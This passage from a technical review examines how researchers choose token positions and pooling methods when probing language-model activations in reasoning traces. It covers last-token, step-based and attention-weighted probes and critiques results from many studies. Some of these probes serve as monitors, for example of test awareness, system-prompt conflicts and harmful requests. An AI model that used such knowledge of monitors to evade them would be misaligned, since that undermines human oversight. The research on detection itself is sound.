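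Across four benchmarks, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 just before the reasoning and 0.609 at the start of the reasoning. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, that probe's AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.929 between the two positions, while another probe's fell from 0.931 to 0.427. Very little text separates the positions, so the prompt's content can't explain these changes. They may reflect the different roles of the two tokens or a change of layer, because the researchers chose the layer separately for each probe and position.

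Formatting can also produce a high score on BBH. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A later activation may also carry information about the task's format, so a high score doesn't show that the probe detected awareness of a test. On two of the other three benchmarks, the confidence interval for the best probe just before the reasoning included chance.

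### Fixed percentages and fixed counts

Probing activations at fixed percentages of the trace can show how predictable an outcome becomes as the reasoning proceeds. Comparing traces this way assumes that they reach similar stages at similar percentages. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments, average trace lengths ranged from about 160 to 1,060 tokens, depending on the model, benchmark and steering outcome, so the 5% mark of an average trace fell between about the 8th and 53rd tokens.

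That may explain the dip. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the traces they print typically begin by restating the request ("The user is asking for..."). At that point the model is predicting the words of the request, and information about tools is of little immediate use for that. The activation at the last prompt token hasn't changed, and later tokens can still attend to it, so a drop in the probe's score at 5% doesn't show that the model has become less certain. Boppana and colleagues found a more extreme case: linear probes trained on single tokens to predict multiple-choice answers were near chance at all positions and layers.

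Percentages also can't be calculated until the trace has ended, so they can't be used to monitor a model while it writes. They can leak the trace's length, too. If an activation reflects how many tokens precede it, a probe at the 50% mark can estimate the total length, which may predict whether the answer is wrong.

A fixed count avoids both problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether an answer will be correct from activations 48 tokens into the reasoning, in models that pass each token through the same layers several times. The cut-off was the latest point at which at least 75% of the training examples had not yet stated an answer. A baseline that used surface features and the activation at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.709, and adding the activations at token 48 raised it to 0.758. The gain was 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089),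 so the first 48 tokens probably added useful information. But DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier, reached 0.770, so this experiment gives no evidence that the activations contained more information than the text.

### The end of the reasoning and of the answer

The last reasoning token is a good place to probe for the model's conclusion. Activations there can't show that the model had a conclusion earlier, and a high probe score is less surprising because the decision often appears in words just before that token. The unsteered "Baby Shark" trace, for example, ends with a note to tell the user that the model can't play the song. A classifier that read only the text could probably do about as well at this position as the nearly perfect probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues.

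*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* examines how quickly the answer becomes readable near the end of a trace. The author gave Gemma-3 27B 500 difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro, each with two options, and applied linear probes to the last 100 positions of each trace. Traces averaged 260 tokens. Probe accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10.

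This is weaker evidence than the other studies. It comes from a 14-week mentorship project that used only 500 independent examples for activations of about 5,000 dimensions. The author also seems to have fitted one probe per layer to all 100 positions together, which would miss an answer that the model represents in different directions at different tokens. The positions did not include the last prompt token, so the late rise doesn't contradict the early predictions in the other studies.

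Waiting for the reasoning to finish can help when the goal is to predict whether the answer is correct. *HSRM* (2026) uses activations to rank several answers to the same problem. For two Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode, it ranked answers better using only activations after the end-of-reasoning marker than using activations from the whole trace. The paper attributes this to wrong hypotheses or errors that a model may represent temporarily and later correct. Because the method reads several positions in the answer, the result supports waiting until the reasoning ends but doesn't show that one token is enough.

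The activation at the last answer token is the natural choice when probing for a property of the finished response, such as whether it is true. A probe at that token runs too late to prevent the model from writing the response.

### The last token against pooling

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* provides the most careful comparison at the end of a text, though it doesn't use reasoning traces. Its texts are short answers to trivia-like questions, labelled true or false, and the first 120 words of restaurant and business reviews, labelled positive or negative. At the last token, the AUROC was between 0.957 and 0.983 for both truth and sentiment in all three models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters.

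The study compared the last token with other summaries in 18 tests and reports 12 of them in detail. After correction for multiple comparisons, the last token was significantly better in eight of the 12: all six against max pooling and two of the three against mean pooling on truthfulness. It was significantly worse in none.

However, the test was unfair to max pooling, which reused the direction fitted at the last token, while mean pooling got a new direction calculated from averaged activations. Suppose true answers score 2 at the last token and false ones score 0, but every comma scores 5 because the direction means something different there. Any answer with a comma then has a maximum of 5, whether it is true or false.

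*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) found that a last-token probe was clearly worse than one using all tokens at detecting whether a user's request contradicts the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives the model. A small neural network on the last token was right in 65 to 82% of cases, depending on the model, while MultiMax, which combines several maxima over all tokens, was right in 77 to 94%. But this comparison is also flawed, because the last-token probe used the final layer and MultiMax used a middle one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moving the last-token probe from 44% to 88% of the model's depth lowered the AUROC for truthfulness and sentiment by about 0.01 to 0.02. If the effect is similar here, the layer explains only a small part of the 12 to 14 point gap, though the tasks and measures differ.

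Zhang and colleagues also report that a "last-token" probe found personal information hidden in long documents only 72% of the time, compared with 100% for MultiMax. But they describe this probe as reading the average of all activations in the last layer, so the result is an example of dilution and provides no evidence about the last token.

### Two conditions for a fixed position

A probe can use a fixed token position if the target has been determined by that point in the trace. This position can be the last prompt token for a property of the prompt, and is usually the last reasoning token or a token in the answer for the conclusion of the reasoning. If the relevant step occurs at different points in different traces, a researcher has to choose the position by its content or combine several tokens.

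The position must also exist and have the same role in every trace. In the forum study, changing the prompt changed that role. When a second prompt told the model to pick an answer first and then calculate its probability, the probes could decode the answer earlier in the trace, and the same distance from the end corresponded to a different stage of the task.

Some traces also lack an end-of-reasoning token because they reach a length limit first. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Qwen3.5-9B opened a reasoning block on 230 of 4,000 factual questions, and 123 of those blocks were still open at the 384-token limit. A researcher who reads the last reasoning token must drop these traces or read another position in them. Dropping them removes the longest traces, which may also come from the questions that were hardest for the model.

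## Which other tokens can be singled out, and how?

When the decisive step comes at a different point in each trace, researchers can choose tokens by their content rather than their position. The probe might use the activation at the end of a step (just before "Step 4", for example), in a sentence that states an intermediate answer, or in a passage that recalls a formula. This avoids most of the dilution from averaging over the whole trace, and a score for one sentence is easier to interpret than a score for 10,000 tokens. But someone has to find these tokens and usually label them too.

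### From a trace to scored steps

The first task is to split the trace into units. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) split at blank lines and at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or a new line. On mathematics problems, this gave an average of 68 to 191 steps per trace, depending on the model and dataset. The rule is quick but rough, since it would make the "2." at the start of a list item a separate step, and would leave a calculation in one piece if it runs over several lines without a full stop.

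Each unit then needs a label. A simple rule can number the steps, and a language model can judge their content. Nikankin and colleagues paid about $150 to have Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 15,000 steps, or about one cent per step. Copying the trace's own label to every step is free, but if only one step in a 100-step trace contains the mistake, the other 99 are also labelled "wrong".

Next, the researcher summarises each unit by one of its tokens or by an average over them, and trains the probe on these summaries. Units from the same question should all go into the same set, either training or test, because steps of the same trace share most of their context. Finally, the researcher combines the unit scores into a trace score by taking the maximum, the mean or the latest score, depending on the target.

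Taking the maximum of step averages works like taking the maximum of rolling means, except that the splitter determines the windows. Suppose a trace has 100 steps of 100 tokens, the token scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and every score in one step is raised by 0.5. That step averages about 0.5, while the highest average among the other steps is about 0.25.

If the splitter places every boundary 50 tokens too late, the shifted passage falls half into one unit and half into the next. Each unit then scores about 0.25, no more than noise alone produces. The maximum of rolling means avoids this problem because it tries every starting point, but its window has a fixed length, and real steps range from two words to a long calculation. A misplaced boundary can be worse for a feature at a single token, since the probe then reads a token with a different role.

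### The token before a step marker

Explicit markers make it easy to split a trace into steps. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B (a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put another marker before the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they recorded the activation at the token just before each marker, after the model had finished one step and before it began the next.

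For each step number, a logistic regression was trained to distinguish the activations before that step from all the others. Accuracy was over 99% for Step 1 at every layer and for Step 2 from layer 2 on. It was close to that for Steps 3 to 5 in the deeper layers of the base and instruction-tuned models.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look. The token before "Step 1" is probably the end of the prompt, which is the same in every trace. The instruction-tuned model wrote 4.5 steps on average, so with one answer marker per trace, a probe that always answered "not Step 1" would be right about 82% of the time. In the distilled model, the probe recognised the token before the answer marker with over 99% accuracy even at layer 0, where an activation holds little beyond the identity of its own token, so that model may just write a distinctive token there.

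Still, some of the signal doesn't depend on the markers. Sun and colleagues applied the same probes to solutions that the instruction-tuned model wrote without formatting instructions. At the best layer for each step, accuracy was between 83% and 93%, compared with an average of 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

They also tested whether activations before the markers predict a wrong final answer. Features from the first two or three steps had an average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63 across layers. This is no better than counting the steps, although a count requires the finished trace. Late features did much better, as the best-layer results for the instruction-tuned model show, averaged over three training runs:

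| Feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.649 ± 0.021 |
| Next-token predictions read from the activations at step boundaries | 0.765 ± 0.027 |
| Activation before the answer marker | 0.837 ± 0.016 |
| The same activation, reduced to 128 dimensions | 0.859 ± 0.023 |
| That activation plus the change over the last step, reduced to 128 dimensions | 0.853 ± 0.038 |

Sun and colleagues found that adding the last change in activations to the final activation did not improve predictions of correctness on average. Their averages therefore don't support their argument that correctness shows in the path the activations take as well as in where they end up. The useful position for predicting correctness was the end of the reasoning, which a researcher can read without splitting the trace into steps.

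The predictor also depended heavily on the format. Its AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.87 (from a single training run) to 0.60 when the solutions were written without formatting instructions, although the model and the kind of question were the same and only the layout had changed. It also fell to 0.73 on the harder problems of MATH-500 and to 0.64 on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU.

Sun and colleagues then used the predictor to decide when to make the model write another step before answering. It flagged about 162 of the 1,319 test answers, and 90 of those flagged were wrong. The extra step corrected 26 of the wrong answers but made 14 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Adding a step to every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, so the predictor was useful here despite its many false alarms.

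### Passages that perform one operation

Step 4 always comes after Step 3, so a probe may recognise a step just from how much text precedes it. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, measured how far position explains a different label, the operation that a passage performs. GPT-5 divided correct traces on mathematics and theorem questions into passages and labelled each with its operation. The analysis covers eight of these operations, including extracting facts from the problem, breaking it into parts, recalling a formula and doing arithmetic.

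To build the position-only classifier, Jeong and colleagues cut each trace into 50 equal intervals. They represented a passage by 50 zeros and ones, with a one for each interval it touches, and trained a logistic regression on these numbers alone. They also trained classifiers on the words of the passage. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight operations, with activations averaged over each passage.

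| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Position alone predicts the operation well above chance, largely because models extract facts at the start and give the final answer at the end. But it doesn't explain the whole result, because the Qwen3-8B probe still had an AUROC between 0.916 and 0.973 when Jeong and colleagues compared only passages from the same fifth of the trace. Only five to seven operations were common enough to test in each fifth. The probe's lead over word counts, at 0.04 to 0.10, is smaller than its lead over position, so word choice explains much more of the score than position does.

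The position-only classifier takes little compute, so any study of token-specific features can include it. In Gemma4-31B, it recognises an operation with an AUROC of 0.75 from just 50 zeros and ones. Without this comparison, the same score from a classifier trained on activations could be mistaken for a discovery about the activations.

Averaging over the passage worked better than reading its middle token. With the simplest readout, the AUROC was 0.938 for the average and 0.873 for the middle token in Qwen3-8B, and 0.872 and 0.793 in Gemma4-31B. Jeong and colleagues found that in the middle layers the signal is spread fairly evenly over a passage, so averaging can reduce the noise without diluting the signal much. For passages of more than 50 tokens, "middle" refers to the middle of a 50-token window, which they centred on the token with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain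 what to write.

GPT-5's labels matched the majority view of human annotators on 64 of the 84 passages they checked (76%). The annotators did not check where GPT-5 had placed the boundaries between passages, so the effect of splitting errors on these results is unknown. On incorrect Qwen3-8B traces, the operation probe recognised the operation almost as well in passages with factual errors (0.955) as in passages without them (0.971), so it does not serve as an error detector.

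### Labels that the step itself contains

A weakness of activations at the end of a step is that the step may have just stated the label. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* located step endings by pattern matching and trained a logistic regression at every layer. In the bracket-matching task, the probes recovered the number of open brackets with 75% to 82% accuracy. The 82% came from Gemma 2 9B, which answered none of the bracket questions correctly. The paper interprets this as a "mapping gap", in which the model represents the right state but can't turn it into an answer.

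But a typical step reads "Seen '{', stack depth is 2." The number comes right before the position the probe reads, so the probe may recover only the number just written. If so, there would be little to explain, since a model can repeat a number from its context and still fail to choose the next bracket.

For logic questions, the probes had to predict at every step whether the final answer was true or false, so all steps in a trace had the same label. Accuracy was 91.7% or 91.8% in all three models, which is surprising because they otherwise behaved very differently. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, so the mix of labels may partly explain the similarity.

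### Measuring which steps matter

The label can also be a step's importance for the answer, rather than its content. Measuring importance requires changing the trace and observing the effect on the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), as Nikankin and colleagues describe it, identifies influential steps by sampling replacements for them. Suppose that 90 of 100 continuations reach a certain answer when a sentence stays in place, but only 60 of 100 do when the model replaces it. The sentence then raises the probability of that answer by 30 percentage points. Resampling compares the sentence with alternatives the model might have written, but at 100 continuations per sentence, a 100-sentence trace would need 10,000 continuations.

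*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* instead corrupts a step (for example, changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "32 eggs"), deletes everything after it, and measures how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. The paper acknowledges that a small fall is ambiguous, because the step may be unimportant or the earlier steps may already have been enough to determine the answer.

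Nikankin and colleagues found that deleting one step often has no measurable effect, so they searched for a small set of steps that is sufficient together. They kept only correct traces on problems the model couldn't solve without reasoning, and removed sentences that give the answer away by themselves. They then found the shortest opening part of each trace after which the model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts.

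Within that part, they used gradients to estimate how strongly each step influences later ones, and labelled steps outside the chain of influence on the answer "removable". They then tried deleting the remaining steps one by one, starting with the least influential. They kept a deletion if the model still answered correctly and still assigned the shortened text a reasonably high probability. They labelled the steps they could not delete "important" and left those deleted in this second stage unlabelled. On HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, 20% to 25% of the steps in the opening part were important.

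These labels take a lot of computation to produce. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, only 938 of 4,886 HARP problems passed all the filters, and each one required many trial deletions, with five answers for each deletion.

The probe was a small neural network that read activations from all layers at once, averaged over a step's tokens. It distinguished important from removable steps with 80% to 84% accuracy across five models and two datasets, where guessing would give 50%. In the DeepSeek 7B model, using any single layer gave lower accuracy, as did using only the first, middle or last token of the step. Accuracy on HARP fell to between 57% and 73% when a model processed the step without the preceding text.

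Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same question from the text and was right at most 60% of the time, even though its input included the whole trace and the probe's input stopped at the step. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information about importance than the text does. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of labelled steps while Gemini was given only a definition. Text classifiers trained on the same labels scored between the two.

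Another of their experiments weakens the conclusion further. They had one model read traces written by another and trained probes on the reading model's activations. These probes were about as accurate as probes on the writing model's activations. A capable model can therefore infer a step's importance from the text, and the result does not show that the writing model's activations contain information about importance that is missing from the text.

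The accuracies may also be somewhat too high. Nikankin and colleagues describe splitting the data by labelled step rather than by question, so steps from one trace could appear in both the training and evaluation sets. They also report results from the training epoch that did best on the evaluation set.

### Sentences that state an answer

Intermediate answers are easier to label, because a program can compare each one with the correct solution. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes can predict from a reasoning model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. In the paper's early-exit experiment, using such a probe to stop the reasoning saved a significant number of tokens. The experiment also showed that models often continue with unnecessary checks after reaching a correct answer with high confidence.

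Labeling each answer is more precise than labeling the whole trace. If a model first gives the correct answer, 18, and later changes it to 20, a trace-level label marks the entire trace as wrong. Labels for intermediate answers mark 18 as right and 20 as wrong, so the probe can learn from the difference.

Finding sentences that state an answer requires another rule. Nikankin and colleagues, who wanted to delete such sentences, searched for boxed expressions and for phrases that begin with a word like "So" or "Therefore", contain "answer" or "result", and give a value. That rule would miss "That leaves 18 eggs." The number of such sentences also varies between traces. A trace with ten of them contributes ten training examples, so traces with many such sentences can dominate the probe's training unless the researcher gives every trace the same total weight.

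### Traces without the chosen token

When Sun and colleagues dropped their formatting instructions, 64.5% of solutions still used "Step" markers. The others used paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block of text. Requiring a format in the prompt, as their main experiments did, makes the markers consistent only in traces generated with that prompt.

For the solutions without markers, Sun and colleagues used paragraph breaks, list numbers and sentence endings as boundaries. This keeps every trace, but the units are no longer comparable. Solutions with step markers averaged 4.6 steps and solutions in a single block averaged 7.7 sentences, so the fourth unit is near the end of a typical marked solution but in the middle of a typical single-block one.

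Dropping traces that lack the marker limits the result to the ones that remain, and replacing the missing activations with zeros can leak the label. Suppose 60% of wrong traces and 20% of right ones lack the marker. A probe that detects only the zeros would reach an AUROC of 0.70. It is safer to score these traces with a separate probe on a feature that always exists, such as the mean activation over all tokens. The researcher should report how many traces each probe covered and how well it did on them, because missing markers could still inflate a combined score.

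### Fixing the rule in advance

Using token-specific features means choosing where to split the trace, which type of step to read, which token within it, and which layer. Trying every combination and reporting the best one inflates the result. Suppose 20 candidate positions all have a true AUROC of 0.60, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 20 will score about 0.66 on average. Measurements on the same traces are correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Choosing the position on one set of questions and reporting its score on another avoids the problem.

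The rule for finding the position must also work on unlabelled traces. Nikankin and colleagues used the correct answer to find the part of each trace to analyse, which is reasonable for studying importance but impossible for a monitor. The worst rules treat the two classes differently. If a researcher takes activations from the first mistaken step of wrong traces and the last step of correct traces, the probe can separate them by how far the reasoning has progressed, without detecting mistakes.

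## How does an attention-weighted probe decide which tokens count?

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token from the same trace-level labels it uses to learn the classification, so the researcher doesn't have to fix a token-selection rule in advance.

It has two learned vectors, each as long as an activation. The query, q, gives every token a rating, r_t = q·h_t, and the softmax function (exponentials divided by their sum) turns the ratings into the weights a_t. The value vector, v, gives every token a score, which is its evidence for or against the label. The probe's output is the weighted average of the scores plus a constant:

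output = Σ a_t (v·h_t) + b

If three tokens have ratings 2, 0 and 0 and scores 3, 0 and 1, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output before adding b is then 2.47, compared with 1.33 for a plain mean of the scores. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 8,193 adjustable values, about twice as many as a linear probe.

The probe uses one vector to rate how much each token counts and the other to score which classification the token supports. McKenzie and colleagues show this with two requests. In the first, "money" and "launder" have high ratings and high scores, and the probe classifies the request as high-stakes. In the second, "jammer" has a high score, but the highest ratings go to "research" and "purposes", which have low scores, and the probe classifies the request as low-stakes.

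An attention probe can't add up evidence over a trace the way a sum would. Its weights add up to 1, so the weighted average can't exceed the highest token score. Twenty tokens that each score 3 produce no more than one token that scores 3 and has all the weight.

### Mean, final token and maximum as special cases

If q is zero, every token is rated 0 and gets a weight of 1/T, which is mean pooling. Scaling q up concentrates the weight on the highest-rated tokens. For example, multiplying q by 4 turns ratings of 2, 0 and 0 into 8, 0 and 0. The top token's weight then rises from 0.79 to 0.999, and the probe reads almost nothing but that token. The ratings depend on each token's content, so if q responds to the ends of reasoning steps, the result is close to a token-specific feature.

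If q points in the same direction as v, the tokens with the highest scores get the most weight, and a large q turns the probe into max pooling over token scores. The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues is an attention probe with q fixed at v divided by the temperature, which they set to 5, so it has only one learned vector.

The ratings described so far depend only on activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adds a learned position bias, m·t, so the rating becomes q·h_t + m·t. With q at zero and m at 1, the final token gets 63% of the weight. With m at 5 it gets 99.3%, so the probe is almost identical to one trained on the final token alone. A negative m favours the start of the text.

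On long traces, even a tiny bias has a large effect. With m at 0.001, the last token in a 1,000-token trace has 2.7 times the weight of the first. In a 10,000-token trace the ratio is about 22,000, so the beginning gets almost no weight.

### Several heads

One query produces one set of weights. If a label depends both on a formula that the model recalls early and on a check that it makes late, a single head has to divide its weight between the two passages. A probe with several heads gives each its own query and value vector and adds up their outputs:

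output = Σ_h Σ_t a_{h,t} (v_h·h_t) + b

Each head distributes its own total weight of 1 across the tokens, so one head can concentrate on the formula without reducing the weight another gives to the check. More heads require more adjustable values. With activations of 4,096 numbers, eight heads need 65,537, or 65,545 with position biases.

### Learning the weights from one label per trace

Nobody tells the probe which tokens matter. Training only compares its predicted probability p with the trace's label y, which is 1 or 0, and adjusts the vectors to reduce the error. With the usual loss for logistic regression, the effect of one token's rating on the loss is

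∂loss/∂r_t = (p − y) · a_t · (v·h_t − s)

where s is the current weighted average of the scores. Suppose a positive trace has four tokens with equal weights and scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 1, p is 0.73, and the formula gives −0.20 for the first token and +0.07 for each of the others. Training moves against these numbers, so it pushes the first token's rating up and the other three down. In a negative trace the directions reverse, and tokens with scores below the average gain weight.

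Training, however, can adjust the ratings only by changing q, which changes the rating of every token with a similar activation in every trace. Over many traces, q comes to give high ratings to the kinds of token whose scores agree with the labels. If commas happen to be more common in wrong answers, they can meet this condition just as well as mistaken calculations.

Implementations usually start close to a plain average over tokens. EleutherAI sets the query to zero and the value vectors to random numbers. *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model that reads text and images will answer correctly, also starts its query near zero and learns which tokens to emphasize from the correctness labels. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, five relevant tokens then start with 0.05% of the weight together. Their share of the first updates is equally small unless their scores differ greatly from the average,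 so the probe has to learn to pick them out from an average that dilutes them.

A probe can also settle on the wrong tokens. When one token has weight a and another has the remaining 1 − a, the effect of a rating is proportional to a(1 − a) times the difference between their scores. The product a(1 − a), which also appears in the proofs of *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023), is 0.25 when the weight is evenly split and 0.0099 when one token has 99% of it. A probe that has concentrated this much on one token therefore learns about 25 times more slowly from the other, so probes with different random starting values may end up with different weights. Bajwa and Poesio train their attention probe from three starting points and average the scores.

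### Updating the output after each new token

A new token changes the weight of every earlier token, because all weights share a denominator. It might seem that a program monitoring a model would have to recompute the whole average at every token. Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers per head are enough: the current average A and the running sum Z of the exponentials. When a token with rating r and score u arrives, the program computes

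β = exp(r) / (Z + exp(r))

A_new = A + β(u − A)

and adds exp(r) to Z. In the three-token example, A is 2.64 and Z is 8.39 after two tokens. The third token has a rating of 0 and a score of 1, so β is 0.107 and the average falls to 2.47, the same result as before. The program can then discard the activation.

In practice it stores the logarithm of Z, because exp(89) is already too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. EleutherAI's position bias doesn't interfere if positions are counted from the first token. Counting from the last token shifts all earlier ratings by the same amount at each step, and an equal shift leaves softmax weights unchanged.

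An attention probe adds very little computation compared with running the model. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a one-head probe on Llama 3.3 70B uses 16,384 operations per token, while the model itself uses about 140 billion per token.

### Where the method came from

Methods for learning how to weight the parts of an example from a single label for the whole existed before probes on language models. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) uses attention to classify a "bag" of items when only the bag has a label. A trace with one label for thousands of tokens presents the same situation.

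Accounts differ on who first applied the idea to a language model's activations. Kramár and colleagues credit Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and EleutherAI knows of no earlier case. But *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) credits a 2024 method by CH-Wang and colleagues for detecting hallucinations in finished answers.

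Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention probe only as a competing method in their test of whether sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features, make better probes. For each side of the comparison, they chose the best method on validation data, then checked which side did better on test data. When every probe read only the last token, the autoencoder features won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens, while the competing probes still read the last token, raised this share to 19.6%. Adding an attention probe to the competing methods reduced the share to 8.7%.

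Much of the autoencoders' apparent advantage therefore came from reading more tokens. But the evidence is thin. The text gives a total of 60 datasets, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. If the total was 46, the attention probe changed the outcome on only five datasets. The experiment also didn't compare attention with mean pooling of the activations.

McKenzie and colleagues made that comparison while testing six ways to combine tokens. They trained each probe three times on synthetic texts of roughly 20 to 200 words and tested it on other datasets. Probes that used only the last token did consistently poorly. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development datasets, but its lead over softmax and the mean was small, and softmax scored slightly higher than attention on the test datasets. Learning a separate query therefore gave no clear benefit over weighting each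 token by its own score. Selective weighting can improve little when the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, as it is in many of these texts.

### EleutherAI's comparison

EleutherAI tested attention probes on more varied tasks from two collections of datasets, using activations from three layers in each of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. The first collection, MOSAIC, contains 11 datasets, including news articles, product reviews, banking queries, code and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The second, Neurons in a Haystack, comes from earlier research on what individual neurons represent, and EleutherAI used only the datasets with one label per text.

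Mean pooling generally beat the last token on MOSAIC, but the opposite was generally true on Neurons in a Haystack, so it is hard to recommend either as a default.

On MOSAIC, an attention probe with eight heads mostly did better than the mean, while the results with one head were mixed. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On Neurons in a Haystack, even a single head improved on the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly match either the mean or the last token, whichever suits the dataset. This is useful when a researcher doesn't know which one will.

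Training did not always find the best solution an attention probe can represent. An attention probe with a zero query is equivalent to mean pooling, and training starts there, yet a single-head probe sometimes ended up worse than mean pooling. An attention probe can also reproduce a last-token probe if its position bias is large enough. Overfitting or incomplete training could explain why the trained probes fell short of these two simpler methods.

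The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a probe's learned numbers, also affected the ranking. EleutherAI trained attention probes for 500 steps with AdamW, the usual choice for neural networks. It trained mean and last-token probes for 2,000 steps with L-BFGS, which suits problems like logistic regression that have no misleading local optima. Mean probes did better with L-BFGS than with AdamW. The eight-head probe beat every mean probe trained with AdamW but only most of those trained with L-BFGS, so training every probe with AdamW will overstate the benefit of attention.

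EleutherAI measured how widely the probes spread their weights by dividing the entropy of the weights, −Σ a_t ln a_t, by the entropy of equal weights on a text of the same length. For example, the weights 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 have an entropy of 0.67 and three equal weights have an entropy of 1.10, so the ratio is 0.61. The ratio generally rose with the number of heads and varied greatly between datasets. A high ratio can be misleading on long texts, because weight spread evenly over 1,000 of 10,000 tokens gives a ratio of 0.75 even though the other 9,000 get no weight.

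### Weights that are too sharp or too flat

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found that softmax weights can become too selective. The team trained small language models on simple stories and trained probes to identify each story's topic, theme, style and narrative feature. Average pooling did poorly, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. Softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token, which works badly for recognising a story's style.

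An unnormalised version worked best "by far". It multiplies each activation by its rating and divides the sum by the number of tokens:

z = (1/T) Σ (p·h_t) h_t

Here p is the learned vector. Tokens don't compete for a fixed total in this formula, and a weight can be negative. Finke and colleagues give no accuracies for the three methods, and say that different setups generally reach equal accuracy after longer training. The fixation may therefore reflect how slowly softmax weights change once they have concentrated, rather than a limit on what the softmax can learn. Finke and colleagues trained on about 250,000 stories, so a shortage of labels probably doesn't explain it.

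*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares three pooling mechanisms, which range from no learned weighting to a great deal. All three combine the tokens within each layer, then combine the layers. Fixed pooling takes a mean or a maximum. The scoring gate is a one-head attention probe whose ratings pass through tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1. Self-attention compares every token with every other before pooling.

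The table gives F1 scores for detecting toxic or harmful requests and accuracy for recognising one of several emotions. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases found, and a perfect score is 100.

| Test | Fixed pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat, GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
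| ToxicChat, Qwen3-30B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama 3.2 3B | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Emotion, Llama 3.2 3B | 69.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |

Probes with more learned weighting scored higher in every row. On IMDB film reviews, where sentiment tends to run through the whole text, scores ranged only from 94.1% to 95.2%.

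Each mechanism weights layers as well as tokens, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing tokens. The gate can't be very selective about tokens, because its ratings lie between −1 and 1 and one token can therefore have at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. Self-attention also has about 35 million parameters, compared with 0.1 million for the gate, so part of its lead may come from capacity. Because self-attention compares all pairs of tokens, its computation grows with the square of the length, which would be a serious problem on a long trace. It also can't use the update with two stored numbers.

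### What length does to the weights

Kantamneni, McKenzie, EleutherAI, Finke, and Meyoyan and Del Corro all tested probes on ordinary texts, most of them short. Kantamneni and colleagues used prompts of 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the stories used by Finke and colleagues average about 225 words. The longest texts used by McKenzie and colleagues have 4,000 tokens, about a sixth of the length of an average DeepSeek-R1 trace on competition mathematics. A probe that weights tokens well on such texts can weight them poorly on a long trace.

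The reason is the shared denominator. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) works out the case in which k tokens have a rating higher by Δ than the other n − k. Together they receive a weight of

k·e^Δ / (k·e^Δ + n − k)

Suppose a trace has five relevant tokens, each with an advantage of 5 and therefore 148 times the weight of an irrelevant token. In positive traces, the scores of these five tokens average 8 and all other scores average 0. Negative traces have the same ratings, but all their scores average 0. Every score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

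| Tokens in the trace | Weight on the five tokens | Average output for a positive trace | Signal-to-noise ratio | Advantage needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 3.42 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 0.55 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
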